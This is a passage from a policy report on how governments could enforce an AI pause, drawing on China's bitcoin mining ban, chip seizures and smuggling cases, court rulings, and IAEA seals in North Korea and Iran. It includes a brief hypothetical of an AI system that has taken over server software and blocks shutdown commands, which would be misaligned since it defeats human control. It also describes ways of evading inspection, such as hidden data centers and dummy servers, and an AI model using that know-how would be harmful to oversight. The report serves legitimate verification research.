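By January 2022 China's reported share was 21.1%, or about 40 EH/s. Cambridge's figures for the United States imply a worldwide total of about 149 EH/s in January 2021. If the total was similar that April, China's 46% share was about 69 EH/s. On this rough estimate, covert mining seven months after the power cuts was running at more than half the level of legal mining before the ban, although some of it may have used newer and faster machines.

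K33 reasonably took the return of mining as proof that banning it is not easy, even for a very authoritarian state. But the ban did cut China's share of the world's mining from nearly half to about a fifth, and it forced the remaining miners to work in scattered places with off-grid electricity.

### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

Mining in China continued for years after the ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country at about 145 EH/s in late 2025, which was 14.1% of the world total and third behind the United States and Russia. Because mining machines had become far more efficient, that was almost as much computing power as the entire network had at the start of 2021. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, which sells services to miners. Its estimates combine pool data, machine sales and the use of mining software, so they are not directly comparable with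 Cambridge's older series.

Much of this mining is probably in Xinjiang, a huge, thinly populated region in the northwest. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites suppliers who described large shipments of machines there, along with unconfirmed rumours of police raids. It had no regional data that could establish where the mining is.

In December 2025 Xinjiang authorities began inspecting mines, and observers' estimates of how much mining then stopped differed by a factor of five. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, cited industry sources who said that as much as 100 EH/s had gone offline. Jack Kong, the head of a chip company, estimated that at least 400,000 machines had stopped.

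TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) then checked the figures for individual pools. The two with the steepest falls, Foundry and Luxor, mostly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their electricity use that weekend. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s in total, but they also have customers in other countries. Nearly all had recovered within days, but SpiderPool was still down about 20 EH/s. Some miners in Xinjiang may also have switched off until the inspectors left and then quietly restarted, which the pool data could not rule out.

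The lower figure fits better with the estimate in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) that China's hashrate fell from 145 to 125 EH/s by the first quarter. Philpot also repeats the figure of 400,000 machines, but at the output per machine that Kong's numbers imply, a fall of 20 EH/s equals only about 80,000 machines.

In his third-quarter update, Philpot estimates China's hashrate at about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the world total. He attributes the decline partly to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, though low bitcoin prices were also pushing older machines offline in most countries. TheEnergyMag suggests that officials had tolerated inconspicuous remote mines, but acted after operators boasted about them on social media.

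Harper's report gives a ratio of 1.3 gigawatts for 100 EH/s. At that ratio, this remaining mining uses about 1.5 gigawatts, and more if the machines are older. The same power would run roughly a million AI chips of the 2022 generation, including the rest of their servers and cooling. Officials may have known about much of this mining and chosen not to act. If the machines were AI chips covered by a pause, that explanation would do little to reassure a foreign government.

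### Why the Chinese government could bear the cost

Many miners lost money as they hurried to sell or ship their machines after the closures. Bitcoin fell as low as $32,309 in June, half its April record, partly because of the crackdown. Hydropower stations in Sichuan lost the miners as customers for electricity they could not always sell elsewhere. Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)* reports plans for new data centers to compensate provinces for the lost revenue.

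The Chinese government had its own reasons for wanting the industry gone. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) considered mining a heavy source of carbon emissions that contributed little to the economy, and the financial authorities disliked bitcoin. Few people in China outside the industry depended on the mines. No hospital or factory stopped when they closed, and bitcoin kept working because machines elsewhere maintained its transaction record.

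A government would lose much more by closing AI data centers than by closing bitcoin mines. The data centers' customers include banks, hospitals and the state, and China's leaders regard AI as a strategic industry. The September notice told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which the government wanted to promote. The mining ban is therefore weak evidence that Beijing, or any other government, would be equally ruthless with computing it values.

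AI sites also cost more to build than mining sites. *Mining Faces AI Competition* (Frances, 2026) cites an estimate that mining infrastructure costs about $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt, against $8 million to $15 million for AI. For a 100 MW site, that is at most $100 million for mining and at least $800 million for AI. An AI company would therefore have a much stronger motive to fight a closure or demand compensation.

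### How well the comparison fits AI

AI has no public record like bitcoin's from which outsiders could calculate the world's total AI computing, so a 40% fall in that total, or a recovery, could go unnoticed. Even with bitcoin's record, analysts could not agree whether Xinjiang had lost 20 or 100 EH/s in one week. Governments in an AI pause would have to estimate total computing from chip sales, power use and inspections, with more room for error and cheating.

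Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise forbidden AI work than forbidden mining. A mining machine can do little except mine, so police who find a warehouse full of them know what it is for. The same AI chips can be used to train a banned model or to analyse medical scans. China could ban all mining, but a pause that allowed some uses of AI would need a way to tell what the chips were doing.

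Frontier training is easier to stop than bitcoin mining in one important respect, because it is harder to spread across small sites. Mining machines work independently, so a thousand sites of 1 MW can make as many guesses as one site of 1,000 MW. They can also stop and start at any time with little harm beyond the lost income, so miners can use remote or intermittent power. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. If the operator scattered 100,000 chips among a hundred old warehouses, this exchange would become much slower, and so would the run, at least with the usual methods. The survival of small mines in China is therefore a poor guide to whether a company could hide frontier training there.

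China's closure of bitcoin mining is a better guide to stopping AI inference than to stopping training, because copies of a finished model can run separately, much like mining machines. Inference would continue at many small sites after electricity to the large ones was cut, so limits on small unmonitored clusters matter in a lasting pause. AI data centers are also more likely than mines to have backup generators, so they would take longer to stop after losing grid power.

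The national scope of the ban may have mattered more than any technical difference. China wanted mining out of its own territory and had little reason to care if the machines restarted in Texas. The ban partly achieved that aim, but it failed as a limit on worldwide mining within six months. Research cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint.

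AI chips could leave a country in the same way, and smugglers already move them across borders in large numbers. The chips need more elaborate buildings than mining machines do, which would slow the move, but some could go into converted bitcoin mines that already have power connections. By 2026, according to Philpot, listed mining companies had announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and several were converting their mines. A pause that included both the United States and China would close off the largest destinations. The remaining countries might struggle to supply enough electricity, as Kazakhstan did, but they would have a strong financial incentive to try.

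## Seizing AI chips or taking them out of service

Bitcoin miners in China kept their machines when they lost electricity in 2021, and many of the machines were soon running again abroad or in remote parts of the country. A government could stop AI chips from being moved and restarted in this way by disabling them in place or seizing them. At a known site, the physical work would take days or weeks. Finding a legal basis for doing this to a company that has broken no law would be much harder.

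### Five ways to stop a chip

The table lists the measures from mildest to most drastic. Its figures are rough estimates for a site with 100,000 chips where nobody obstructs the work.

| Measure | Labour | Time to reverse | Damage to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the servers off | A few operators, for minutes | Minutes to hours | Stops all work on those servers |
| Unplug them | A small team of electricians, for hours | Hours | Stops all work in those racks |
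| Remove cables or parts | About 100 technicians per shift, for two or three days | One to several weeks, if the parts are undamaged | The same, for longer |
| Cart the racks away | About 100 workers per shift, for two weeks | One to several months | The same, and neighbours on the same cooling pipes may have to stop too |
| Destroy the chips | As for removal, plus shredding | A year or more, to buy and install replacements | Permanent, unless customers find other machines |

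Operators can switch servers off selectively if their records show which customer uses which machine. But the command goes through software, and an AI system that had taken over that software could block or undo it. Electricians can avoid this problem by opening the breakers by hand. If they open the breakers closest to the racks, the site's backup power can't keep the servers running.

Both measures suit an emergency stop, but they wouldn't last long without guards or tamper-evident seals, because anyone who can reach a breaker can switch it back on. Removing equipment takes longer, but the owner then can't restart until someone returns or replaces it.

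### Moving 1,390 racks or 44 tonnes of cable

Suppose the 100,000 chips sit in Nvidia's GB200 racks. According to Nvidia, each rack holds 18 compute trays with four AI chips each, and nine switch trays that carry data between all 72 chips. Bundles of copper cable connect the trays at the back, next to the pipes for the cooling liquid. The site needs about 1,390 racks. According to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, each rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kW, so together they weigh about 1,890 tonnes and draw about 167 MW.

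To take a rack away, a crew must shut it down, drain the coolant, disconnect the pipes, power and network, and roll it to a loading dock. The equipment in Lenovo's *Installation guidelines* for this kind of rack includes a mechanical lift, a coolant drain kit and a nitrogen cylinder. Assume that four people need six hours per rack and that 25 such crews work at any time, day and night:

days = racks × hours per rack ÷ (number of crews × 24)

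1,390 × 6 ÷ (25 × 24) ≈ 14 days

If a truck carries 14 racks, or 19 tonnes, the job takes about 100 truckloads.

Taking only the cable bundles would be much quicker. PC Gamer's *Imagine how big Nvidia's GB200 AI superchip is in person* reports that each rack's bundle, called the NVLink spine, weighs 70 pounds (32 kg) and contains 5,000 cables. All 1,390 spines would weigh about 44 tonnes, a little over 2% of the weight of the racks, and would fit in three trucks. If two people need two hours per spine, the same 100 workers per shift would finish in 2.3 days. The handling times are assumptions, so the ratio of about six to one between the two jobs is more useful than either total. Technicians could instead pull out the switch trays, which have handles for the purpose, but they would then have to drain, label and store about 12,500 of them.

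A rack without its spine is much worse at training but still works in part. The compute trays keep their power, cooling and ordinary network ports. Each tray could still run models small enough to fit on its four chips, and the owner could try to train over the slower network between trays. Removing the spines would therefore disrupt training more than inference, as a partial power cut would. Crews could also take the power supplies, which Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* treats as replaceable parts. That would stop the rack completely until the owner found replacements, so a government would also have to control sales of spare parts.

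### Smuggled chips on a pallet

American agents have already seized AI chips, though on a much smaller scale. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The government said it had seized more than $50 million in "Nvidia technologies and cash". The announcement's headline mentions only chips, but the chips alone were probably worth less than that total.

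A Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) describes the main seizure. On 10 May 2025 agents learned from a logistics company that 14 pallets of goods were in its New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were coming. Two days later an undercover agent watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand, "SANDKYAN". The next day agents moved everything to a government-controlled warehouse. They valued the chips and other items at more than $30 million. Afterwards members of the alleged smugglers' group chat asked a worker for the licence plates of the vehicles that had taken the servers.

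The operation took only three days from the tip to the removal, but it was small. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), about a different smuggling case, cites an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. With eight chips in each server, that is roughly $35,000 per chip, so $30 million would buy about 850 chips. The site in the example above has well over a hundred times as many.

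Other seizures have been even smaller. In a Tampa case, agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200 chips after the smuggling ring had exported 400 older ones (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth $12 million (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*). In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers had already gone to China.

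A seizure may not stop the buyer either. The Wire China reports that after agents detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025, he switched to the warehouses around New York. The agents discovered that route three months later, but a smuggler with more routes might have lost only one shipment.

These cases are little help in judging how hard it would be, legally, to seize a working data center. The chips were contraband, meaning goods that someone possesses or moves illegally. Officials can detain such goods as evidence or to prevent an illegal export, and a court can order their permanent forfeiture without paying the smuggler. The chips were also in boxes, so nobody's medical records or payroll depended on them, and the owner had good reason not to come forward. A company that bought its chips legally and runs them in its own building can challenge the seizure in court the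 same morning, and its customers might join the challenge.

A change in policy can weaken a government's case even against smuggled chips. After President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to approved Chinese customers, a Houston judge ordered prosecutors in a smuggling case to hand over White House communications about the policy. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge had indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused. He withdrew the order in mid-June 2026 but delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). If a government seized AI chips as too dangerous to run while licensing similar chips elsewhere, it could expect every owner to cite those licenses in challenging the seizure.

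### Truman and the steel mills

The best-known American case on seizing lawful property in use is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a national strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons, and on 8 April 1952 he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government.

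The companies sued at once. On 9 April a federal judge refused to block the seizure. On 29 April another judge ruled against it, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two laws allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes.

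Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion is now the usual guide. It says the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president goes against its will. Congress hasn't rejected a proposal to seize AI data centers, so a president could argue that it has been silent, which Truman's lawyers could not easily do. But a seizure law passed in advance would be far safer legally.

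Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted eight weeks, even though the courts moved unusually fast. For an emergency stop of a few days, losing in court in the second month might hardly matter, but a lasting pause needs legal authority that courts will uphold. Truman also had an advantage that someone stopping AI would lack, because the mills kept producing and selling steel except during a strike of a few days after the ruling of 29 April. The companies objected to government control and to the wage increase they feared, but the seizure was meant to keep their customers supplied. An AI company whose servers were shut down could show a judge much larger and more immediate harm.

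### Paying the owner

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Truman's defenders argued that the steel companies could claim money later. Black replied that earlier cases left doubt about whether owners could recover anything for property that officials had taken unlawfully. An owner who might never be paid has a stronger case for stopping a seizure at the start, so a statute that promised payment would make the seizure easier to defend.

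How much the government owes may depend on whether it takes the chips or only forbids their use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes physical possession of movable goods, in that case raisins. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment, because the owners kept their land. A government trying to save money would therefore prefer to leave the racks in place and forbid their use. Courts have also long excused officials who destroy a building to stop a fire from spreading. That reasoning might cover servers running an AI system in the middle of an attack, but it would be hard to apply to a precaution against future models.

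At $3 million per rack, an informal price relayed by PC Gamer, the racks at the example site would cost about $4.2 billion. If they have a useful life of five years, they lose about $2.3 million of value a day, whether or not anyone uses them. The site would bring in $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year, if every chip were rented at $2 an hour, a price for older chips. If the chips sat idle, the owner would save only about $240,000 a day on electricity, at $60 per megawatt-hour, and would still owe interest, rent and most wages.

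A two-year pause could leave the owner with undamaged racks that few customers wanted, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The owner could then restart the racks but would not recover the financial loss. If the pause also halted production of new chips, the old ones might hold their value better or even gain value.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands took control of a foreign-owned technology company without moving any equipment. The company, Nexperia, is based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) explains that in September 2025 the Dutch government feared Nexperia would transfer its technology and production to China. Under a 1952 law on the availability of goods, the economics ministry barred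 the company for a year from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff.

This was closer to a freeze than a government seizure, though some accounts call it a seizure. Shortly afterwards a Dutch commercial court, the Enterprise Chamber, went further. It suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, and put Wingtech's shares under independent management. In February 2026 it ruled that these measures would stay in force during an investigation that could run until August 2029. The legal authority has held up much better than Truman's did, partly because the Dutch ministry had a statute and the court had a separate basis for acting.

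China quickly restricted exports of Nexperia chips from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. About 70% of the company's shipments came from that plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers soon ran short of the chips. In November 2025, after talks, the Dutch government suspended its order less than two months into its planned year, and China eased the restrictions.

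The Dutch authorities could control the head office but not the factories in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that the Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025. Wingtech sued Nexperia and three executives in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and in August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries for three years. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech and its founder, Zhang, in November for damages that Wingtech puts at $2 billion. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that Wingtech wants $8 billion from the Dutch government, although legal experts doubt it will get that much.

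A government that seized foreign-owned AI chips would face the same two problems. It could reach only the machines on its own territory, and the owner's home country could retaliate by cutting off the imports the seizing country needed most. China might restrict minerals or components, and the United States could withhold chips, software or cloud services. The Nexperia dispute concerned cheap parts whose shortage was costly for carmakers. Frontier AI chips matter more to both governments than those parts, so the retaliation would probably be stronger, unless the two had agreed on the seizures beforehand.

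### Who would keep the chips

A government that seizes 1,390 racks acquires one of the world's larger AI training clusters, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a month. Its rivals would have to believe it was storing the racks and not using them, and so would domestic companies if the government had its own AI project. A suspicion that the state was training on confiscated hardware could wreck an attempt at a lasting pause.

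Storing the racks in an ordinary warehouse offers some protection, because it lacks the 167 MW of electricity and the large liquid-cooling system needed to run the whole set. Moving the racks to a building that has both would be a big, visible job. But 14 racks hold about a thousand chips and need only 1.7 MW. Someone could take that many and leave 99% of the racks behind, so the custodian would need a proper inventory and regular counts by outsiders.

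Even counting an owner's servers may not show whether the real machines are there. In August 2025 a compliance team at Super Micro, an American server maker, recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors claim these were nonworking dummies and the real machines were already in China. Four months after the count, according to the indictment, a broker and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a government inspection. The broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, while one Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. An owner ordered to surrender its chips could try similar tricks, so whoever received them would have to power up at least a sample.

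The Dutch court's independent managers at Nexperia are a rough model for a neutral custodian of AI chips, though the company's owner, Wingtech, doesn't consider them neutral. The managers have proposed that outside investors take majority control of the business outside China, which Wingtech calls "an expropriation" in a filing quoted by Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the managers deny planning to divide the company but are testing investors' interest in a majority or minority stake. Temporary custody may thus end in a sale, so chip owners would have reason to demand a written return date and terms for what happens if the pause outlasts it.

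Splitting the equipment between two parties would reduce the need for trust. The owner could keep the racks in its building while another party, perhaps a rival government, held the spines and power supplies. The holder would gain nothing by cheating, because 44 tonnes of cable is useless for training without the chips. The owner could not easily run the chips without the missing parts, but could have the site working again within weeks of getting them back. The arrangement would fail if the owner could buy or make replacements, which is a real danger where the owner's country has a strong electronics industry.

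Destroying the chips would remove the fear that someone might use them, and several countries could send witnesses. But it would cost the example site's owner about $4.2 billion in hardware. Governments would be reluctant to do that for a pause they expected to end, and a country that destroyed its chips first would have to trust the others to follow.

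## Seals and inspectors in North Korea, Iran and Syria

A government can switch off AI chips, seal them and leave them in place instead of destroying them or hauling them away. Nuclear inspectors, most of them from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), have worked this way for decades. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not secretly use their uranium and reactors to build such weapons. Its work in North Korea and Iran, and that of chemical weapons inspectors in Syria, is the best evidence of what seals and visits could do for an AI pause.

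### How a seal works

The IAEA's traditional seal is a metal button about the size of a coin. An inspector loops a wire around something such as the handle of a vault door, threads it through two holes in the button's base, knots it and snaps a copper cap over the knot. No one can then open the door without cutting the wire or forcing the cap.

A cheat could break a seal and fit a new one, so each seal has a hidden mark. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, by the anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun, describes how technicians drip molten solder into the cap, scratch it by hand as it hardens, and photograph the pattern. When the seal comes back from the field, they cut it open and compare the scratches with the photograph. The metal costs about $3, but handling and checking bring the total to as much as $40. The IAEA has also developed an aluminium and polycarbonate seal that inspectors can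 verify on site.

Putting one $40 seal on each of the 1,390 racks in the earlier example would cost about $56,000, for hardware worth some $4.2 billion. Blocking every way in is harder. A seal on a rack's front door is useless if technicians can take off the back, and a seal on a circuit breaker does not stop anyone from running a new cable around it. Inspectors also need reliable tags, or they could spend years guarding dummy servers. NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* distinguishes a seal from a tag, which identifies a particular item and may be as simple as a serial number.

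An ordinary seal sends no signal when it breaks, so nobody knows until an inspector comes to look. This limits how much warning it can give:

useful warning = time the forbidden work takes − time before anyone notices the broken seal

If inspectors visited a sealed site every 90 days, the operator could cut the seals the day after a visit. With 100,000 chips, the operator could finish the 29-day training run from the earlier example and copy the weights out of the building two months before the inspectors returned. The inspectors would discover the cut seals too late to prevent either.

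Cameras can cut the delay to hours or less. The IAEA has more than 1,400 of them, which transmit their data or store it for the next visit. Its newer cameras have tamper-evident housings and long-lasting batteries, so an operator cannot disable them just by cutting the power. Footage can also show who opened a door and what they removed. But a camera pointed at a running server cannot show what the chips are computing, so seals and cameras work best on machines that are supposed to be off.

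### What a broken seal proves

A broken seal shows only that somebody may have had access. Weichselbraun lists several innocent explanations, such as a crew knocking the seal with equipment or the inspector tying the wrong knot. If technicians find a slip knot under the cap, they cannot rely on the seal, even if nobody went near the door. The inspector then checks any camera footage and asks the operator what happened. If the seal was protecting a large amount of nuclear material, inspectors have to go back quickly and count it again.

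An intact seal is not perfect proof either. IAEA technicians consider the metal seal robust because nobody is known to have opened one undetected. But an expert whom Weichselbraun quotes says that, by definition, "defeated seals are never detected". A rival state would have far more money and skill than a thief to defeat seals, so a long AI pause would probably need several kinds of seal and regular design changes.

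Inspectors would also learn less from recounting AI chips than from recounting nuclear material. If all the plutonium is still in the vault, nobody has made a bomb from it. But training a model does not use up chips, so inspectors could find all 100,000 in their racks and still not know whether the operator had run them for a month. They would need other evidence from the time between counts, such as readings from an electricity meter that the operator did not control.

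### North Korea's frozen reactors

In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors analysed samples and found that the declared plutonium did not match the waste, which suggested that the country had made more than it admitted. North Korea then refused them access to two sites that seemed connected with nuclear waste, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

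The United States and North Korea settled the crisis that October. Their deal, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), gave North Korea one month to freeze its existing type of reactor and the related plants, and required it to dismantle them eventually. In return, the United States would arrange for new reactors of a different type, with a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in the meantime.

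The freeze covered five facilities, most of them at Yongbyon, north of the capital. They were a small working reactor, a plant that made its fuel, a reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. More than 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in a pond beside the small reactor.

The IAEA typically sent only two inspectors at a time to watch all this, for about two weeks. They normally visited more than one facility a day, telling the North Koreans the evening before, and could also carry out a surprise inspection within an hour. Fifteen cameras ran around the clock. Two people were enough because hardly anything was supposed to move. A data center full of switched-off racks might need as few, but one still serving hospitals and banks would need many more, because technicians would be opening racks and replacing parts every day.

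The freeze at these facilities lasted eight years, and the reactor made no new plutonium in that time. This record is better than most critics of the deal acknowledge, but it covers only the sites where inspectors were present.

In October 2002 the US government announced that a North Korean official had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can produce bomb material without a reactor. North Korea later denied having admitted this. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The visit made the American claim more believable, but it did not show how far the work had got by 2002.

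Centrifuges are easier to hide than a large AI training site. Two thousand early-model centrifuges probably need no more than a few hundred kilowatts, while the AI site needs roughly 100 megawatts. The AI site's operator would also have to get rid of the heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a cheat might build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. These methods are plausible for a state but expensive for a full-size site, and a small cluster would be much easier to hide.

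Nuclear work leaves physical traces that inspectors can detect. Waste samples showed that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false, and particles of enriched uranium on equipment revealed some of Iran's past nuclear work. Training an AI model in secret leaves no such residue in the building, so an AI agreement would have to rely more on records of how many chips the factories had made and where each one had gone.

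Checking an old declaration is slow, even with physical traces to examine. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration, and North Korea never agreed to let it start. If governments had to establish how many AI chips each country already owned, they might want the pause to begin long before they finished counting.

### How the freeze ended

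After the dispute over enrichment, the American-led consortium that supplied the oil stopped its deliveries from December 2002. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze and asked it to remove the seals and cameras. The agency asked for talks. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed:

- On 21 December the North Koreans cut most of the seals at the small reactor and interfered with the cameras.
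- On 22 December they cut all the seals at the pond containing the used fuel.
- On 23 and 24 December they did the same at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant.
- On 27 December they told the IAEA to withdraw its inspectors, and the last two prepared to leave on 31 December.

The inspectors watched much of this happen. The IAEA describes North Koreans covering the cameras and turning them to the wall. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that by 26 December the North Koreans had also moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, while the two inspectors were still in the country. The inspectors could only report it. They took the cut seals and the cameras' recordings back to Vienna.

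The freeze had lasted eight years, but the inspectors left only 19 days after North Korea's letter. After that, outsiders had no confirmed information about what the country was doing with the rods. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* warned that restoring the same freeze might be impossible, depending on what had happened while the inspectors were gone. Even in the best case, there would be new doubts about how much plutonium North Korea had.

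One weakness was that North Korea could dispute the inspectors' legal right to stay. It argued that they were there under its deal with the United States, so their job ended when the freeze did. The IAEA replied that a separate agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still required them to stay. North Korea then announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, claiming it had already served the rest in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal. An AI agreement could state that inspectors must remain for a fixed period after a party quits. This would remove the legal excuse, though inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter its sites.

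A second freeze was shorter. In July 2007 inspectors returned, confirmed that the five facilities had shut down and applied new seals. In September 2008 they removed the seals from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request. They left the country on 16 April 2009. North Korea had blown up the small reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras in 2008, but by 2013 it had connected the reactor to another cooling system and restarted it.

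### Iran's negotiated suspension

In 2002 satellite images revealed two nuclear facilities that Iran was building without having told the IAEA, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations. Centrifuges that make fuel can also make bomb material if they enrich the uranium much further, so Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to stop. In October 2003 it agreed to a voluntary suspension of enrichment while they negotiated.

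The two sides soon disagreed about what that meant. Iran at first stopped little more than running uranium gas through centrifuges and kept making centrifuge parts. In early 2004 it promised to stop most of that work too, but in the middle of the year it removed seals and started again. A new deal, the Paris Agreement of November 2004, explicitly covered making, assembling and testing centrifuges, as well as converting uranium ore into gas at Isfahan. Iran then asked to keep 20 sets of centrifuge parts for research. It dropped the request after the Europeans objected, and the parts stayed unused under IAEA cameras.

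Negotiators for an AI pause would face similar arguments about post-training, tests of new chips and small experiments that improve methods for later large runs. Exempt activities can matter a lot. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told an Iranian audience that the country had been installing equipment at Isfahan while it talked to the Europeans about Natanz. Similarly, a ban on only large training runs would let companies finish new data centers and start training as soon as the ban ended.

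Iran restarted uranium conversion at Isfahan in August 2005, shortly after learning that the European offer would fall well short of its hopes. It announced the decision on 1 August. The next day the Europeans warned that a restart would end the talks, according to Langenbach, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Iran let the IAEA install extra cameras, then began feeding uranium into an unsealed part of the plant and cut the remaining seals on 10 August. On 11 August the IAEA's board urged Iran to let inspectors put the seals back, though its resolution accepted that the suspension was voluntary and not legally binding. Scoop's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Urges Iran To Reverse Decision Resuming Uranium Conversion* explains that, with the new cameras in place, the restart did not breach the NPT.

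Weichselbraun compares this with the removal of seals in 2004, when the IAEA said that its monitoring could not be considered effective without them, yet governments hardly reacted. In 2005 the agency could still follow the work at Isfahan, but the broken seals made headlines around the world. The following month the board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, over secret work that the agency had already described in 2003. Weichselbraun argues that the reaction was stronger in 2005 because the Paris Agreement had turned the seals into a promise to three governments. If she is right, the political response to a broken seal may depend little on how much the inspectors can still see.

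The seals at Natanz and two related sites covered centrifuge parts, special steel and aluminium, and manufacturing equipment, according to an IAEA (2006) statement. On 3 January 2006 Iran told the agency it would resume research, and on 10 and 11 January it removed the seals while inspectors watched. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) reports that Iran put gas into a single centrifuge on 11 February and into a linked group of ten four days later. Iran planned to start installing 3,000 centrifuges before the end of the year.

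On 4 February the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Two days later Iran stopped allowing the additional inspections it had accepted since 2003 and demanded that the agency remove its extra seals and cameras by mid-February. Inspectors could still watch the enrichment at Natanz but could no longer effectively monitor centrifuge research elsewhere. Governments that punished a breach of an AI pause would face the same risk, because the offender could respond by restricting monitoring.

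### Warning and prevention

In both countries the inspectors gave prompt warning, and in both the work restarted anyway.

| | North Korea | Iran (Natanz) |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces the restart | 12 December 2002 | 3 January 2006 |
| First seals removed | 9 days later | 7 days later |
| IAEA board refers the case to the Security Council | 62 days later | 32 days later |
| Work resumes | Reactor restarts after about 11 weeks | Enrichment starts after 39 days |
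| First UN sanctions | October 2006, after a nuclear test | December 2006 |

The inspectors probably could not have done much better. The governments announced what they were going to do, and inspectors were present when the seals came off. But other countries were not willing to do anything in response that would have changed those decisions. In April 2003 the Security Council expressed "concern" about North Korea. It imposed sanctions only after the country had tested a nuclear weapon, nearly four years after the inspectors left.

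In 2002 there was some time to act. The Los Angeles Times (2002) quotes Joe Biden, then a senator, as saying that North Korea could build four or five more weapons within months if it reprocessed the used fuel. A sealed data center could restart within hours and run an existing model the same day, though the training run in the example would take 29 days. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council 25 days after the first seals came off at Natanz, but took 53 days in North Korea's case. At North Korea's pace, a cheat would have finished training more than three weeks before the referral.

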